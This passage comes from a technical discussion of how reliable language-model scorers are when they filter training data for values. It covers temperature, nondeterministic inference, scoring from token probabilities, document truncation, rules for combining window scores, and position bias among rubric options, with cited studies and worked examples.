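The models also compared the two answers to each question directly, 50 times. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict, and it averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rate varied widely between questions. With each model, eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%, while GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. The two ethics questions had an average flip rate of 0% with one model and 27% with the other, but two questions are too few to draw any conclusion about ethical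 judgements.

Flip rates understate how often two runs differ. The paper equates a rate of 14% with one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, but the first run may have been in the minority. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 20%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some flips come from the order rather than from sampling.

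*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used more texts and fewer repeats. Three open models judged the same material three times at a temperature of 0.6, and Krippendorff's alpha measured how well the runs agreed. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, they picked the better of two conversations or declared a tie.

| Model | Alpha, summary consistent or not | Alpha, better of two conversations |
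|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

An alpha of 0.326 is very low. If a model used both labels equally often, two of its runs would disagree on about a third of the summaries, compared with about a tenth at 0.788. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier associate better agreement with newer and larger models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so size alone can't explain the differences.

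In the remaining task, which is closer to scoring documents for values, the models rated summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek and Qwen3 had good run-to-run agreement on coherence and factual consistency but poor agreement on fluency. This may be because fluency is harder to judge, or because most of the summaries were about equally fluent, which alone would lower alpha. A developer who rates pages for several values should expect the same problem and compute the repeat statistics for each value separately.

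Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed agreement on the yes-or-no task. Alpha went from 0.326 to 0.322 for Llama, from 0.628 to 0.613 for DeepSeek and from 0.788 to 0.780 for Qwen3. DeepSeek and Qwen3 already reason before they answer, so the evidence that asking for reasoning doesn't make labels more consistent comes mainly from Llama.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports much steadier scores. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, run locally, scored each of 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The rubric described five bands of about 20 points, and the models returned only an integer. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

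This steadiness may partly come from the judges' temperature setting, which the paper doesn't report. Despite the high rate of exact agreement, the few scores that did change moved a long way. Llama's within-answer standard deviation averaged 0.277 points over all 300 answers, but only about eight answers had any variation, so their standard deviations must have averaged around 10 points. Three scores have that standard deviation when, for example, two are equal and the third is 22 points away, which is more than a full band of the rubric. Qwen changed its scores on about 23 answers, by roughly half as much.

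Tiwari also had nine people rate every answer. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, but the averages of their ratings correlated at only 0.275 with Llama's scores and 0.340 with Qwen's. On average, Llama scored the answers 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen nearly 10 points higher. Run-to-run noise can't explain gaps of this size when so few scores changed. Llama repeated its scores more often than Qwen but was further from the human ratings.

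### The same texts at two or more temperatures

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a small test of how temperature affects numerical scores. A judge model scored 30 replies five times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average standard deviation of a reply's scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

The judge ordered the replies about equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 between its average score and the level of sycophancy the researchers had assigned to each reply. This is limited evidence that a filter would be reliable, because the replies came from three widely separated levels, ten from each, and the correlation used the average of five scores. Pages near a filter's cutoff differ much less, and a pipeline that scores each page once has no average to rely on.

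Yagubyan repeated the direct comparisons, but not the numerical scoring, ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% with GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% with GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them the runs split evenly. Shuffling the order of the answers could produce an even split even if the model always gave the same verdict for a given order.

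Hosted models differ a great deal in how much a lower temperature steadies their scores. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score real questions and answers from a company chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 1. Each score ran from 0 to 1, and the prompt required reasoning before each one. At a temperature of 0, the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell almost to zero, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became clearly steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely improved, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1.

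Completeness scores varied most overall. Value scores may behave more like completeness scores than relevance scores, since rating either values or completeness requires the model to decide how much is enough, but this is speculation. Average scores were about the same at both temperatures. Scores for individual documents could still have shifted, because the quarrel page and its mirror image move in opposite directions, which leaves the overall average unchanged.

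Lau found that at a temperature of 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score on every run, but the scores for a few swung between 0 and 1. The prompt said that any answer amounting to "I don't know" must score 0 on everything, and the scores would swing this way if the model applied that rule on only some runs. Value rubrics could have the same problem, since a model could also apply the worst-passage rule in Maini and colleagues' rubric inconsistently. Some of the variation may also come from recording errors, because Lau found that the program sometimes recorded an incorrect score when a reply was in the wrong format.

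Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that scoring at temperature zero is steadier but less accurate, but their evidence for the loss of accuracy is weak. On the summary task, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. Without sampling, it was 58.4% for Llama, 69.3% for DeepSeek and 79.2% for Qwen3. A single sampled run averaged 59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4%. None of these differences is larger than the standard deviation between the sampled runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs did better than either by one to three points, but that is a benefit of combining runs and doesn't show that a single run without sampling is worse than a single sampled one.

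### Why scores still move at zero

Even if the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can give different replies, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes the model's probabilities vary between runs.

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes thousands of such sums for every token, and their rounding errors, though far smaller than in this example, slightly change the logits.

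Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes an explanation by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the order changes from one call to the next mainly because the load on the server changes. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive. Thinking Machines Lab rejects as the main cause a common explanation, that graphics processors do many calculations at once and the order depends on which finishes first. According to the company, running a model usually involves no step where the finishing order affects the result.

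LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how batch size affects a model's arithmetic. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic split long sums into blocks, and how they split them depends on the batch size. The same page can therefore get slightly different logits when it arrives with three other requests than when it arrives with thirty, even though the developer has changed nothing and has no way of seeing the difference.

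Such tiny changes matter only when two tokens are almost tied. On the quarrel page, a 3 is twice as probable as a 4, so their logits differ by about 0.69, and rounding won't normally close that gap. The score could easily change on a page where a 3 has a probability of 0.4801 and a 4 has 0.4799. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), on language models as safety judges, reports that some judges changed their votes between runs at temperature zero, and attributes this to nearly equal logits for the two options. It suggests that such a change may be harmless, since it can mean that the two answers are about equally safe, and recommends repeating the runs and averaging.

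That reasoning is sound for a judge that answers at once, but it applies less directly to one that reasons first. A near-tie between two words early in an explanation may have nothing to do with values, but the model continues from whichever word it picks and may reach a different score. Longer explanations also contain more near-ties. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between runs, a 300-token explanation would change somewhere about 26% of the time, though most of these changes would affect only the wording. This may be one reason Lau still found variation at temperature zero with prompts that asked for reasoning, although Gemini's near-perfect repetition shows that written reasoning doesn't always cause variation.

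The remedy is to make the arithmetic independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab released versions of the affected operations that always add in the same order, and LMSYS built on them for SGLang, an open program for running language models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies. The replacement operations made all replies match, with an overhead of about 34%. Morph sells a code-editing model and these are headline figures from its blog, so they are a rough guide at best. With the same overhead, the 27-day pipeline of Felipe and colleagues would take about nine days longer.

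Developers can use this fix only if they run the model themselves or their provider offers such a mode. It is useful for an audit, where someone else needs to reproduce the exact scores, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. A page nearly tied between 3 and 4 will get the same score every time, but which score it gets will still depend on rounding.

On a private machine, by contrast, scoring the same pages in the same order may recreate the same batches, so a repeat test would show no variation even without the fix. Shuffling the pages between repeats avoids this.

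### When the setting is missing

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute in which a language model marks answers as pass or fail. The tool did not specify a temperature or a seed when it called the grader, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without warning. Identical runs then gave different verdicts on answers near the pass mark, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs for a single answer.

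Tamba then set the temperature explicitly in 690 calls to models from two providers. Setting it to zero reduced the changes in verdicts but didn't eliminate them. One or two of seven borderline answers still received different verdicts even when the software could choose only the most probable token. Random sampling can't explain those changes, but differences in the arithmetic can. Because all seven answers were borderline, this result isn't an estimate of how often verdicts change overall.

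Some newer models don't support changing the temperature. Tamba reports that the setting is deprecated in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A request that runs without an error doesn't prove that the temperature took effect, so a developer using a recent reasoning model should check the documentation for the exact version and how the interface responds to the setting. If the setting is unavailable, the developer can still measure the repeat error and average over calls. Developers who run open models themselves can still choose the temperature.

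### Scoring from the token probabilities

When a scorer answers with a single digit, the developer can skip the random draw. The software reads the probability of each possible score and calculates the average directly:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{\sum_v v\,p_v}{\sum_v p_v}$$

For the quarrel page, this method gives an average score of 3.2 in one call. Estimating the same average with a standard error of 0.1 by sampling at a temperature of 1 would take 36 calls.

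Felipe and colleagues switched to this method when they couldn't read many of Llama 3.1 70B's replies. They forced the model to output a digit, rescaled the probabilities of the five scores to add up to 1 and cut the resulting average to two decimal places. The same model's yes-or-no labels had an alpha of 0.326 in *Rating Roulette*. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but when a model's sampled answers vary that much, a method without sampling could make its scores much more consistent.

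Rounding also barely changes the average. If it shifts the probabilities of a 3 and a 4 from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, the score from greedy decoding rises from 3 to 4, while the average rises from 3.499 to 3.501.

The average depends on which probabilities the software reports. Some software may return them after applying the temperature, and Felipe and colleagues used 0.7. For a page with a 90% probability of a 5 and a 10% probability of a 1, the average is 4.6 from the original probabilities and about 4.8 from those at 0.7. The difference is small here, but it would shift the averages of all pages with a similar split in the same direction, so the developer should find out which probabilities the software returns and use the same kind throughout.

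Forcing a digit can also hide a problem. Suppose the model puts 95% of its probability on the beginning of a refusal and 5% on the five digits. After rescaling, the page gets a normal-looking score based only on the 5%. The sum of the digit probabilities before rescaling reveals such cases and is easy to save with each score. Pages with a low sum belong with the unreadable replies in the repeat test.

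Most texts in TheBlueScrubs still got the maximum score for safety and ethical standards. The model must have put nearly all its probability on the top digit for these texts, so averaging produced few intermediate scores. The model was overconfident about some texts, and reading the probabilities can't correct that. When Felipe and colleagues compared a sample of its scores with those of clinicians and GPT-4o, Llama had missed a small number of cases that at least one other rater scored 2 or lower.

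The method works less well after written reasoning, because the digit's probabilities then depend on the explanation that happens to precede it. Suppose 60% of explanations lead to a 3 with 95% probability and otherwise to a 4, and the other 40% lead to a 4 with 95% probability and otherwise to a 3. The calculated average is 3.05 after the first kind of explanation and 3.95 after the second. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

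$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid w)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[x \mid w])$$

In this example the total is 0.242, of which 0.048 comes from drawing the digit and 0.194 from drawing the explanation. Using the token probabilities removes only the 0.048, about a fifth. To reduce the rest, the developer has to generate several explanations and average over them, or drop the explanation from the prompt.

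The scale also matters. Each score from 0 to 5 fits in one token, but a model may write 10 or 85 as two tokens, and the probability of the token 1 would then include replies that continue to 10. Letters or single digits avoid this problem.

This method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text. An interface that reports just the few most probable tokens may omit some of the scores. This matters little if their probabilities are tiny, but more if the model spreads its probability across the scale. When the probabilities aren't available, repeated sampling can be used instead. G-Eval, an earlier scoring method that Haldar and Hockenmaier describe, drew 20 scores from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1 and weighted each score by how often it came up. At a temperature of zero, those 20 calls would have returned nearly the same score each time.

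## How much of the document the scorer reads

Developers often send a scorer only part of a long document but usually use its score to keep or drop the whole document, so text that no model has rated can end up in the training corpus. Lowering the temperature or taking a weighted average of token probabilities doesn't help if the scorer isn't given the passage that matters.

### Why developers cut documents

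Every language model has a context limit, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The rubric, the document and the reply must all fit within it. Many large models now accept very long inputs, so the limit matters most for the small classifiers that do most of the scoring.

Compute matters even when the whole document fits in the model's context window. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web corpus from the company Essential AI, with labels for topic, page type and quality. The corpus holds 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per document. A model with half a billion parameters labelled them all in roughly 90,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 GPUs. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied its training labels was 50 times slower, so labelling the whole corpus with it would have taken around 4.5 million GPU-hours.

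The largest single saving in that project came from cutting the average reply from 791 tokens to 51, which made the small model ten times faster. Once replies are that short, though, reading the input becomes most of the work. Idahl and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model read 50,100 prompt tokens a second on one processor and wrote 3,900. At 27 documents a second, that is about 1,860 prompt tokens per document, of which some 800 are instructions. Cutting every document at 512 tokens would reduce the tokens read by at least 29%. If each document came with their full annotation prompt of about 14,000 tokens, the same cut would save only about 4%, unless the software reused its processing of the shared instructions. So a developer with a long rubric and ordinary web pages may gain very little from cutting the documents.

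For very long documents, reading half the text can cut the scoring time by more than half, because the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows faster than the length. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored documents of at least 128,000 tokens. Reading 64,000 tokens instead of 128,000 reduced the time per document from 16.55 to 7.25 seconds.

### Ways of cutting

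The simplest method keeps the first tokens and discards the rest. Keeping the beginning and the end can catch a conclusion or a comment section with the same number of tokens, but it loses the middle. A third method samples passages from across the document. Jia and colleagues combined the last two in one of the selection methods they compared. A judge model classified pairs of fragments from distant parts of a document by whether the later one depended on the earlier one. If a fragment was too long, the model received its first 512 and last 256 tokens, with dots in place of the middle. The document's score was the share of pairs labeled dependent.

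The developer can also split the document into consecutive windows, score each one and combine the results. This covers all the text, but the developer pays to send the instructions with every window, and the model judges each window without the rest of the document.

A cut may lower a score even when the missing text is harmless. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses four quality ratings, one of which is cleanliness, and this includes having complete sentences and an appropriate length. A sound article that stops mid-sentence would look unclean by this standard. A value scorer might similarly give a lower score to an article that is cut between an accusation and the reply. It probably helps to cut at the end of a paragraph and tell the model that it is reading an extract, though the developer should then use the same wording for every document, cut or not.

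Text can also be lost before the scorer reads the document. *Essential-Web v1.0* has a label for content lost when a program downloaded the page or extracted its text. On a random sample, the large model's agreement with reference annotators on this label was 0.66 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the small model's was 0.48. A developer who relies on a small model to flag incomplete pages will therefore miss some.

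### What two filtering pipelines read

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) filtered 500 million German web documents for coherence, information value and educational quality. They closely followed the method behind FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of English web text. First, Llama 3.3 70B scored 500,000 documents, each cut to at most 4,096 tokens. The team then trained one small classifier per property on those scores and ran the classifiers, which read at most 1,024 tokens of each document, on the full collection. Idahl and colleagues instead chose a type of model that can take in up to 64,000 tokens, partly so that it could read long documents whole.

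| Scorer | Text it receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues, large model | At most 4,096 tokens | One score per property |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues, classifiers | At most 1,024 tokens | One score per property |
| Idahl and colleagues | Whole document, within a 64,000-token context | 18 labels |
| Jia and colleagues, judge model | Sampled fragments, long ones cut to 512 + 256 tokens | Share of dependent pairs |

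A random sample of the German documents averaged 786 tokens, so a limit of 1,024 may look generous. But the standard deviation was 1,725 tokens, which means that a few documents are very long. Suppose 90 of 100 documents have 400 tokens each and the other ten have 4,260 each. The average is again 786. A 1,024-token limit affects only ten documents, but it hides 41% of all the text from the classifier. The real lengths are more uneven than these. (The comparison is approximate, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.)

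The filters also tended to select longer documents. Those that passed the information-value filter averaged 1,494 tokens, well above the classifier's limit, so the classifier probably read only part of many of them. The language models in the study then trained on the complete documents.

The large model read up to 4,096 tokens of each document, but the classifiers trained on its scores read only the first 1,024. When later text determined a score, the classifier had to learn that score without seeing the reason for it. At best, it can predict the average score of documents that open in the same way. At the filter cutoffs, the classifiers' F1 scores were 90% for coherence, 79% for information value and 72% for educational quality. The shorter limit may cause some of the errors, but Aynetdinov and colleagues don't separate its effect from other causes. Retraining a classifier on scores that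 the large model gave after reading only 1,024 tokens would show how much the difference in limits matters.

Truncating documents can also distort comparisons between corpora. *It's All Training* (2026) used the labels from Idahl and colleagues' model to compare a synthetic corpus with web pages, PDFs and Wikipedia articles on safety and other properties. A scorer that read only the first 512 tokens would have scored many PDFs on their title page and table of contents, but most short web pages in full. Some of the difference between the corpora would then come from the truncation.

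### Why an opening may mislead about values

The title and first paragraph usually show what a page is about, and clumsy writing tends to run throughout. But a document's values can depend on one passage anywhere in the text, or on how a later passage treats an earlier one. A short story may follow a swindler with obvious enjoyment for 3,000 tokens and show what he did to his victims in the last 300. An essay may set out a racist argument at length before refuting it. A friendly article about a new playground may have hostile comments underneath.

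This argument rests on examples rather than measurement. On most pages, the attitude in the opening probably matches the rest, so truncating the text might change very few scores. But the examples suggest two different errors.

In the playground case, the scorer misses a passage. If a document of *N* tokens contains *k* objectionable passages, each equally likely to fall anywhere, and the scorer reads the first *W* tokens, the chance that it misses all of them is roughly

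$$P(\text{miss}) = \left(1-\frac{W}{N}\right)^k$$

If harmful passages are placed at random, a scorer that reads only the first 2,048 tokens of an 8,000-token page has a 74% chance of missing the passage when there is one, and a 41% chance of missing all of them when there are three. These figures are too low for passages that always come at the end, such as comments, because the scorer misses them every time. These misses make long pages look cleaner than they are. Under the rubric by Maini and colleagues, the worst passage sets the score, so removing a passage can only leave the correct score unchanged or make it safer.

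In the story and the essay, the scorer reads the objectionable passage but misses the context that changes its meaning, so it rates the page too harshly. It can also rate a page too favorably, for example if it reads a warm tribute at the start but misses the later text that shows the tribute is sarcastic. As with a change of temperature, errors in both directions may cancel in the corpus average.

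### Scoring the first half of very long documents

Jia and colleagues scored the same documents at different lengths, although their score has nothing to do with values. They wanted to find long documents in which later text depends on earlier text, as training material for models that handle long inputs. A language model estimated the probability of each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with about 4,000 tokens of it. A token counted as a key token if the longer context made it at least about seven times as probable and its probability then exceeded about 14%. The document's score was the share of key tokens:

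$$\rho = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} k_i$$

where *W* is the set of tokens that count towards the score, and $k_i$ is 1 for a key token and 0 otherwise. The team kept documents with a share above a cutoff, 5% in the main experiments.

Of the documents that the team selected after scoring the first half of each document, 76% to 92% also passed when the model scored the full length, depending on the cutoff. The percentage of full-length selections that also passed at half length is generally lower, because full-length scoring usually selected more documents. For instance, if half-length scoring selects 1,000 documents, full-length scoring selects 1,400, and both select 840, the overlap is 84% of the first set but 60% of the second.

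The two scores had a correlation of 0.83 and a rank correlation of 0.77. Both figures cover only documents that scored above a low threshold on at least one reading. For the "full length" reading, the model read at most the first 128,000 tokens of a document.

Part of the disagreement may be a uniform shift in scores. In a sample of 30,000 documents, the share of key tokens rose steadily from the start of a document to the end, partly because later tokens have more text before them. Scoring only the first half should therefore give lower scores on average, which would explain why fewer documents passed the same cutoff. A developer who changes how much text a value scorer reads should check the average score, since moving the cutoff may remove some of the disagreement.

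The change in selection hardly affected the models the team trained on the documents. On the benchmark the team used to choose its settings, the average was 56.23 with both half-length and full-length scoring. Scoring the second half gave 55.70, a difference no larger than the spread between repeated training runs elsewhere in the study. Eight scattered windows with the same total length did about as well as the first half. Scoring less than half gave worse results. At the benchmark's longest inputs, scoring the first quarter gave 47.2 points and the first eighth 46.1, compared with 49.9 for half and 50.0 for the full length.

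I would not expect value filtering to be this forgiving.

Two useful documents can replace each other in training, so different selections may produce equally capable models, but keeping a harmless page does nothing to offset a hateful one that the filter also keeps. The share of key tokens is also an average over tens of thousands of tokens, so an estimate from half the document should be fairly accurate, whereas a value score can depend on one paragraph.

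### Testing length and repeats together

An ordinary repeat test can't detect the effects of truncation, because the document is cut at the same point on every repeat. A scorer that always receives the same 512 tokens can have zero variance across repeats, whatever the rest of the document contains.

Sampled passages are a partial exception. If the software draws new passages for each repeat, the scores will vary with the passages, which reveals some of the error. A fixed random seed keeps this error hidden because every repeat uses the same passages.

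To measure the effect of length, the developer scores each document at 512 tokens, at 2,048 tokens and in full, with five repeats at each length. Here are invented results for the playground article, on a scale from 0 to 5 where higher is better, with the hostile comments starting near token 2,000:

| Text read | Five scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
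| First 2,048 tokens | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| Full document | 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1.6 | 0.55 |

The shortest reading, 512 tokens, gives the most repeatable scores, but they are also the furthest from the full-length score. A developer who chose the length by repeat variance alone would pick it. In other cases, a short extract could give less repeatable scores than the whole document, since it may be ambiguous where the whole document is clear.

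Over many documents, the developer computes the difference between the two averages for each one:

$$D_d = \bar{x}_{d,512} - \bar{x}_{d,\text{full}}$$

The average of these differences estimates the uniform shift. Their variance includes some repeat error, which the developer subtracts to estimate the variance of the document-specific shifts:

$$\hat{\sigma}_s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(D_d) - \frac{\mathrm{SEM}_{512}^2 + \mathrm{SEM}_{\text{full}}^2}{5}$$

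Suppose the differences average +0.3 points with a variance of 0.50, and the standard error of measurement is 0.5 points at both lengths. Repeat error accounts for 0.10 of the variance. The remaining 0.40 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, so truncation shifts documents relative to one another by more than the noise in a single score. Lowering the cutoff or adding repeats at 512 tokens can't correct these shifts.

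The sample should consist mostly of documents longer than 2,048 tokens, because shorter ones are identical in at least two of the conditions and would make the effect look smaller. The developer can add a random sample to estimate how much truncation matters for the corpus as a whole. The developer should run all three lengths on the same days in shuffled order, with the same instructions in the same place. A fourth condition, the last 512 tokens, would show whether the end of a document tends to score differently from the opening. Without the fourth condition, 200 documents need 3,000 calls. If the full documents average 6,000 tokens and the instructions take 2,000, the input is about 15 million tokens, which costs roughly two dollars at GPT-4o-mini's price.

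A model may overlook a passage in a long text, so the full-length score isn't necessarily right. People should read the twenty or so documents where the two scores differ most and decide which score fits better.

### Combining the scores of separate windows

If a developer scores windows separately, the rule for combining the scores can matter more than the noise in any one of them. Suppose another article, about a volunteer, fills four windows of 512 tokens. The first three score 5, 4 and 4, and the fourth, which contains insulting comments, scores 1. The developer drops documents that score below 2, rewrites those that score at least 2 but below 4, and includes those at 4 or above more than once in the training data.

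| Rule | Document score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | Drop |
| Mean | 3.5 | Rewrite |
| Maximum | 5 | Repeat |

The mean also depends on whether each window is weighted by its length. If the comments fill only 100 tokens, weighting raises the mean from 3.5 to about 4.1, which changes the verdict from rewriting to repeating.

Document length also affects the rules differently. If one window scores 0 and the rest score 4, the mean is 3.0 for a document with four windows and 3.8 for one with 20, so the same hateful passage counts for less in a longer document. The minimum is biased against longer documents, because each extra window is another chance of a mistakenly low score. If a harmless window has a 2% chance of such a score and the errors are independent, the minimum will be wrongly low for about 8% of harmless documents with four windows and about 33% of those with 20. Scoring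 the lowest window again before dropping the document would remove many of these false alarms.

The rule for combining passage scores should depend on the rubric. If the worst passage sets the score, use of the minimum fits a scale where higher is better, and the maximum fits one where higher is less safe. If the rubric asks how well a text upholds some standard overall, a mean weighted by length fits better. Taking the maximum on a scale where higher is better keeps any document with one good passage, which filters are rarely meant to do. Jia and colleagues tried a version of the minimum by keeping only documents whose first and second halves both passed, and it did no better than using the first half alone. However, they were trying to find useful documents, not to exclude harmful ones.

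No rule for combining window scores can restore context that every window lacked. The windows of the swindler story might score 1, 1, 2 and 4, while a reader of the whole story would give it a 4. The minimum and the mean are both too low, and the maximum is right only by luck. A developer could put a short summary of the preceding text before each window, or have the model take notes on each window and then score the notes together. Both methods add generated text that can vary between runs, so the repeat test has to include generating the summaries or notes.

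For pages like the one about the volunteer, separate windows offer a simpler option: the developer can delete the comments and keep the article.

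## Where the document, rubric and score options stand in the prompt

Even when a scorer reads the whole page, its score can depend on how the developer has arranged the prompt. The developer can put the document before or after the rubric, and can list the score levels from 0 to 5 or from 5 to 0. If the prompt uses several values as criteria, or holds several pages, the developer also chooses their order. None of these choices changes what a page expresses, but experiments show that the order of the levels and the order of the criteria both affect scores. There is much less evidence on the order of the pages and on whether the document comes before or after the rubric.

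As with truncation, an ordinary repeat test can't detect these effects, so the developer has to change the arrangement on purpose.

### The order of the score levels

Picking a score from a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and a model may favour options in certain places on the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. The models rated 2,816 combinations of text and criterion, using chatbot replies from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, stories from HANNA and news summaries from SummEval. The team set the temperature to zero except when testing its effect.

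For a rubric with five levels, the team wrote ten versions of the list of scores. Five run upwards from different starting points (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five run downwards in the same way, so each score appears in each position twice. A model with no preference for any position therefore picks each one 20% of the time. For example, if it gives a story a 4 in all ten calls, it picks each position twice.

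| Scorer | First option chosen, SummEval | Last option chosen, SummEval | Strength of place preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.72 |

The last column comes from a statistical model of the choices. The chance that the scorer picks level *ℓ* for text *i*, when that level stands in place *s*, is proportional to

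$$e^{\gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s}$$

Here $\gamma_{i\ell}$ is how well the level fits the text, $\beta_\ell$ is the scorer's general tendency to choose that level, and $\alpha_s$ is its tendency to choose whichever level is in that place. The table gives the standard deviation of $\alpha_s$ across the places, averaged over the four collections. Moving a level from an average place to one with $\alpha_s$ one standard deviation higher about doubles the level's odds if the standard deviation is 0.72, and raises them by about 16% if it is 0.15.

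All six models were given the same prompts, yet GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last. A developer therefore can't rely on one order for every model, and replacing the model may reverse the effect. Model size didn't predict the strength of the preference either, since the larger GPT-OSS model had the weakest preference and the larger Gemma model the strongest.

The preference was about as strong at a temperature of 1 as at 0. It appeared on scales with two, three, five and nine levels, and for five of the six models it was weakest with three or five. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference. Writing the rubric as running prose instead of a list made the preference 21% stronger, so the list format isn't the cause. The best change to the prompt was adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, which cut the average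 strength of the preference by about a third.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score answers with the score levels listed from 1 to 5 and then from 5 to 1. Reversing the list changed between 20% and 46% of the scores, depending on the model and the collection. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had the highest rate, while GPT-4o stayed below 24%.

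These percentages overstate the effect of order, because Li and colleagues didn't also rerun the unchanged prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* that two identical runs at temperature zero, the setting Li and colleagues used, disagreed on 2% to 36% of scores. If 30% of scores change when the developer reverses the list and 20% change when the developer reruns the same prompt, only the extra 10 percentage points are evidence of an order effect.

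### A 0-to-5 rubric in both directions

The quarrel page from the discussion of temperature had a 10% chance of a 2, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4, for an average of 3.20. Suppose those are the chances when a score's position in the list of options has no effect on the scorer's choice. The scores 2, 3 and 4 are third, fourth and fifth on a list that runs from 0 to 5, and fourth, third and second on one that runs from 5 to 0.

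If the scorer prefers later places, each step down the list might multiply an option's weight by 1.5, which is about as strong as the preferences of the two Gemma models. On the ascending list, the weights become 0.10, 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90 and 0.30 × 2.25 = 0.675. Dividing by their sum gives chances of 6%, 54% and 40%, and an average of 3.34. On the descending list, the extra weight goes to the low scores and the average is 3.05. The mean of the two averages is 3.20, so the preference cancels out.

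| What the scorer favours | Ascending | Descending | Mean of both | Mean of 12 balanced orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Later places, 1.5 times per step | 3.34 | 3.05 | 3.20 | 3.19 |
| The two middle places, 1.5 times | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
| The digit 4 in any place, 1.5 times | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

Rotating the list removes a preference for its middle positions, but reversing it does not, because 2 and 3 occupy the two middle places in both directions. With six levels, the scheme used by Xu and colleagues has six upward and six downward rotations, and the mean over all twelve returns to 3.20. No reordering removes a preference for a digit, since the preference moves with it. General leniency and any misreading of the page remain for the same reason.

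The example also shows which pages an order effect will move most. If each step multiplies an option's weight by *f*, the page's average moves by roughly

$$\Delta \approx \pm \ln(f)\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the page's scores without the preference. For the quarrel page this is 0.41 × 0.36, or 0.15 points. A page that is almost certain to score 0 has almost no variance and stays put. Changing the order is therefore a document-specific shift, and it falls mainly on the pages whose scores were already unsteady.

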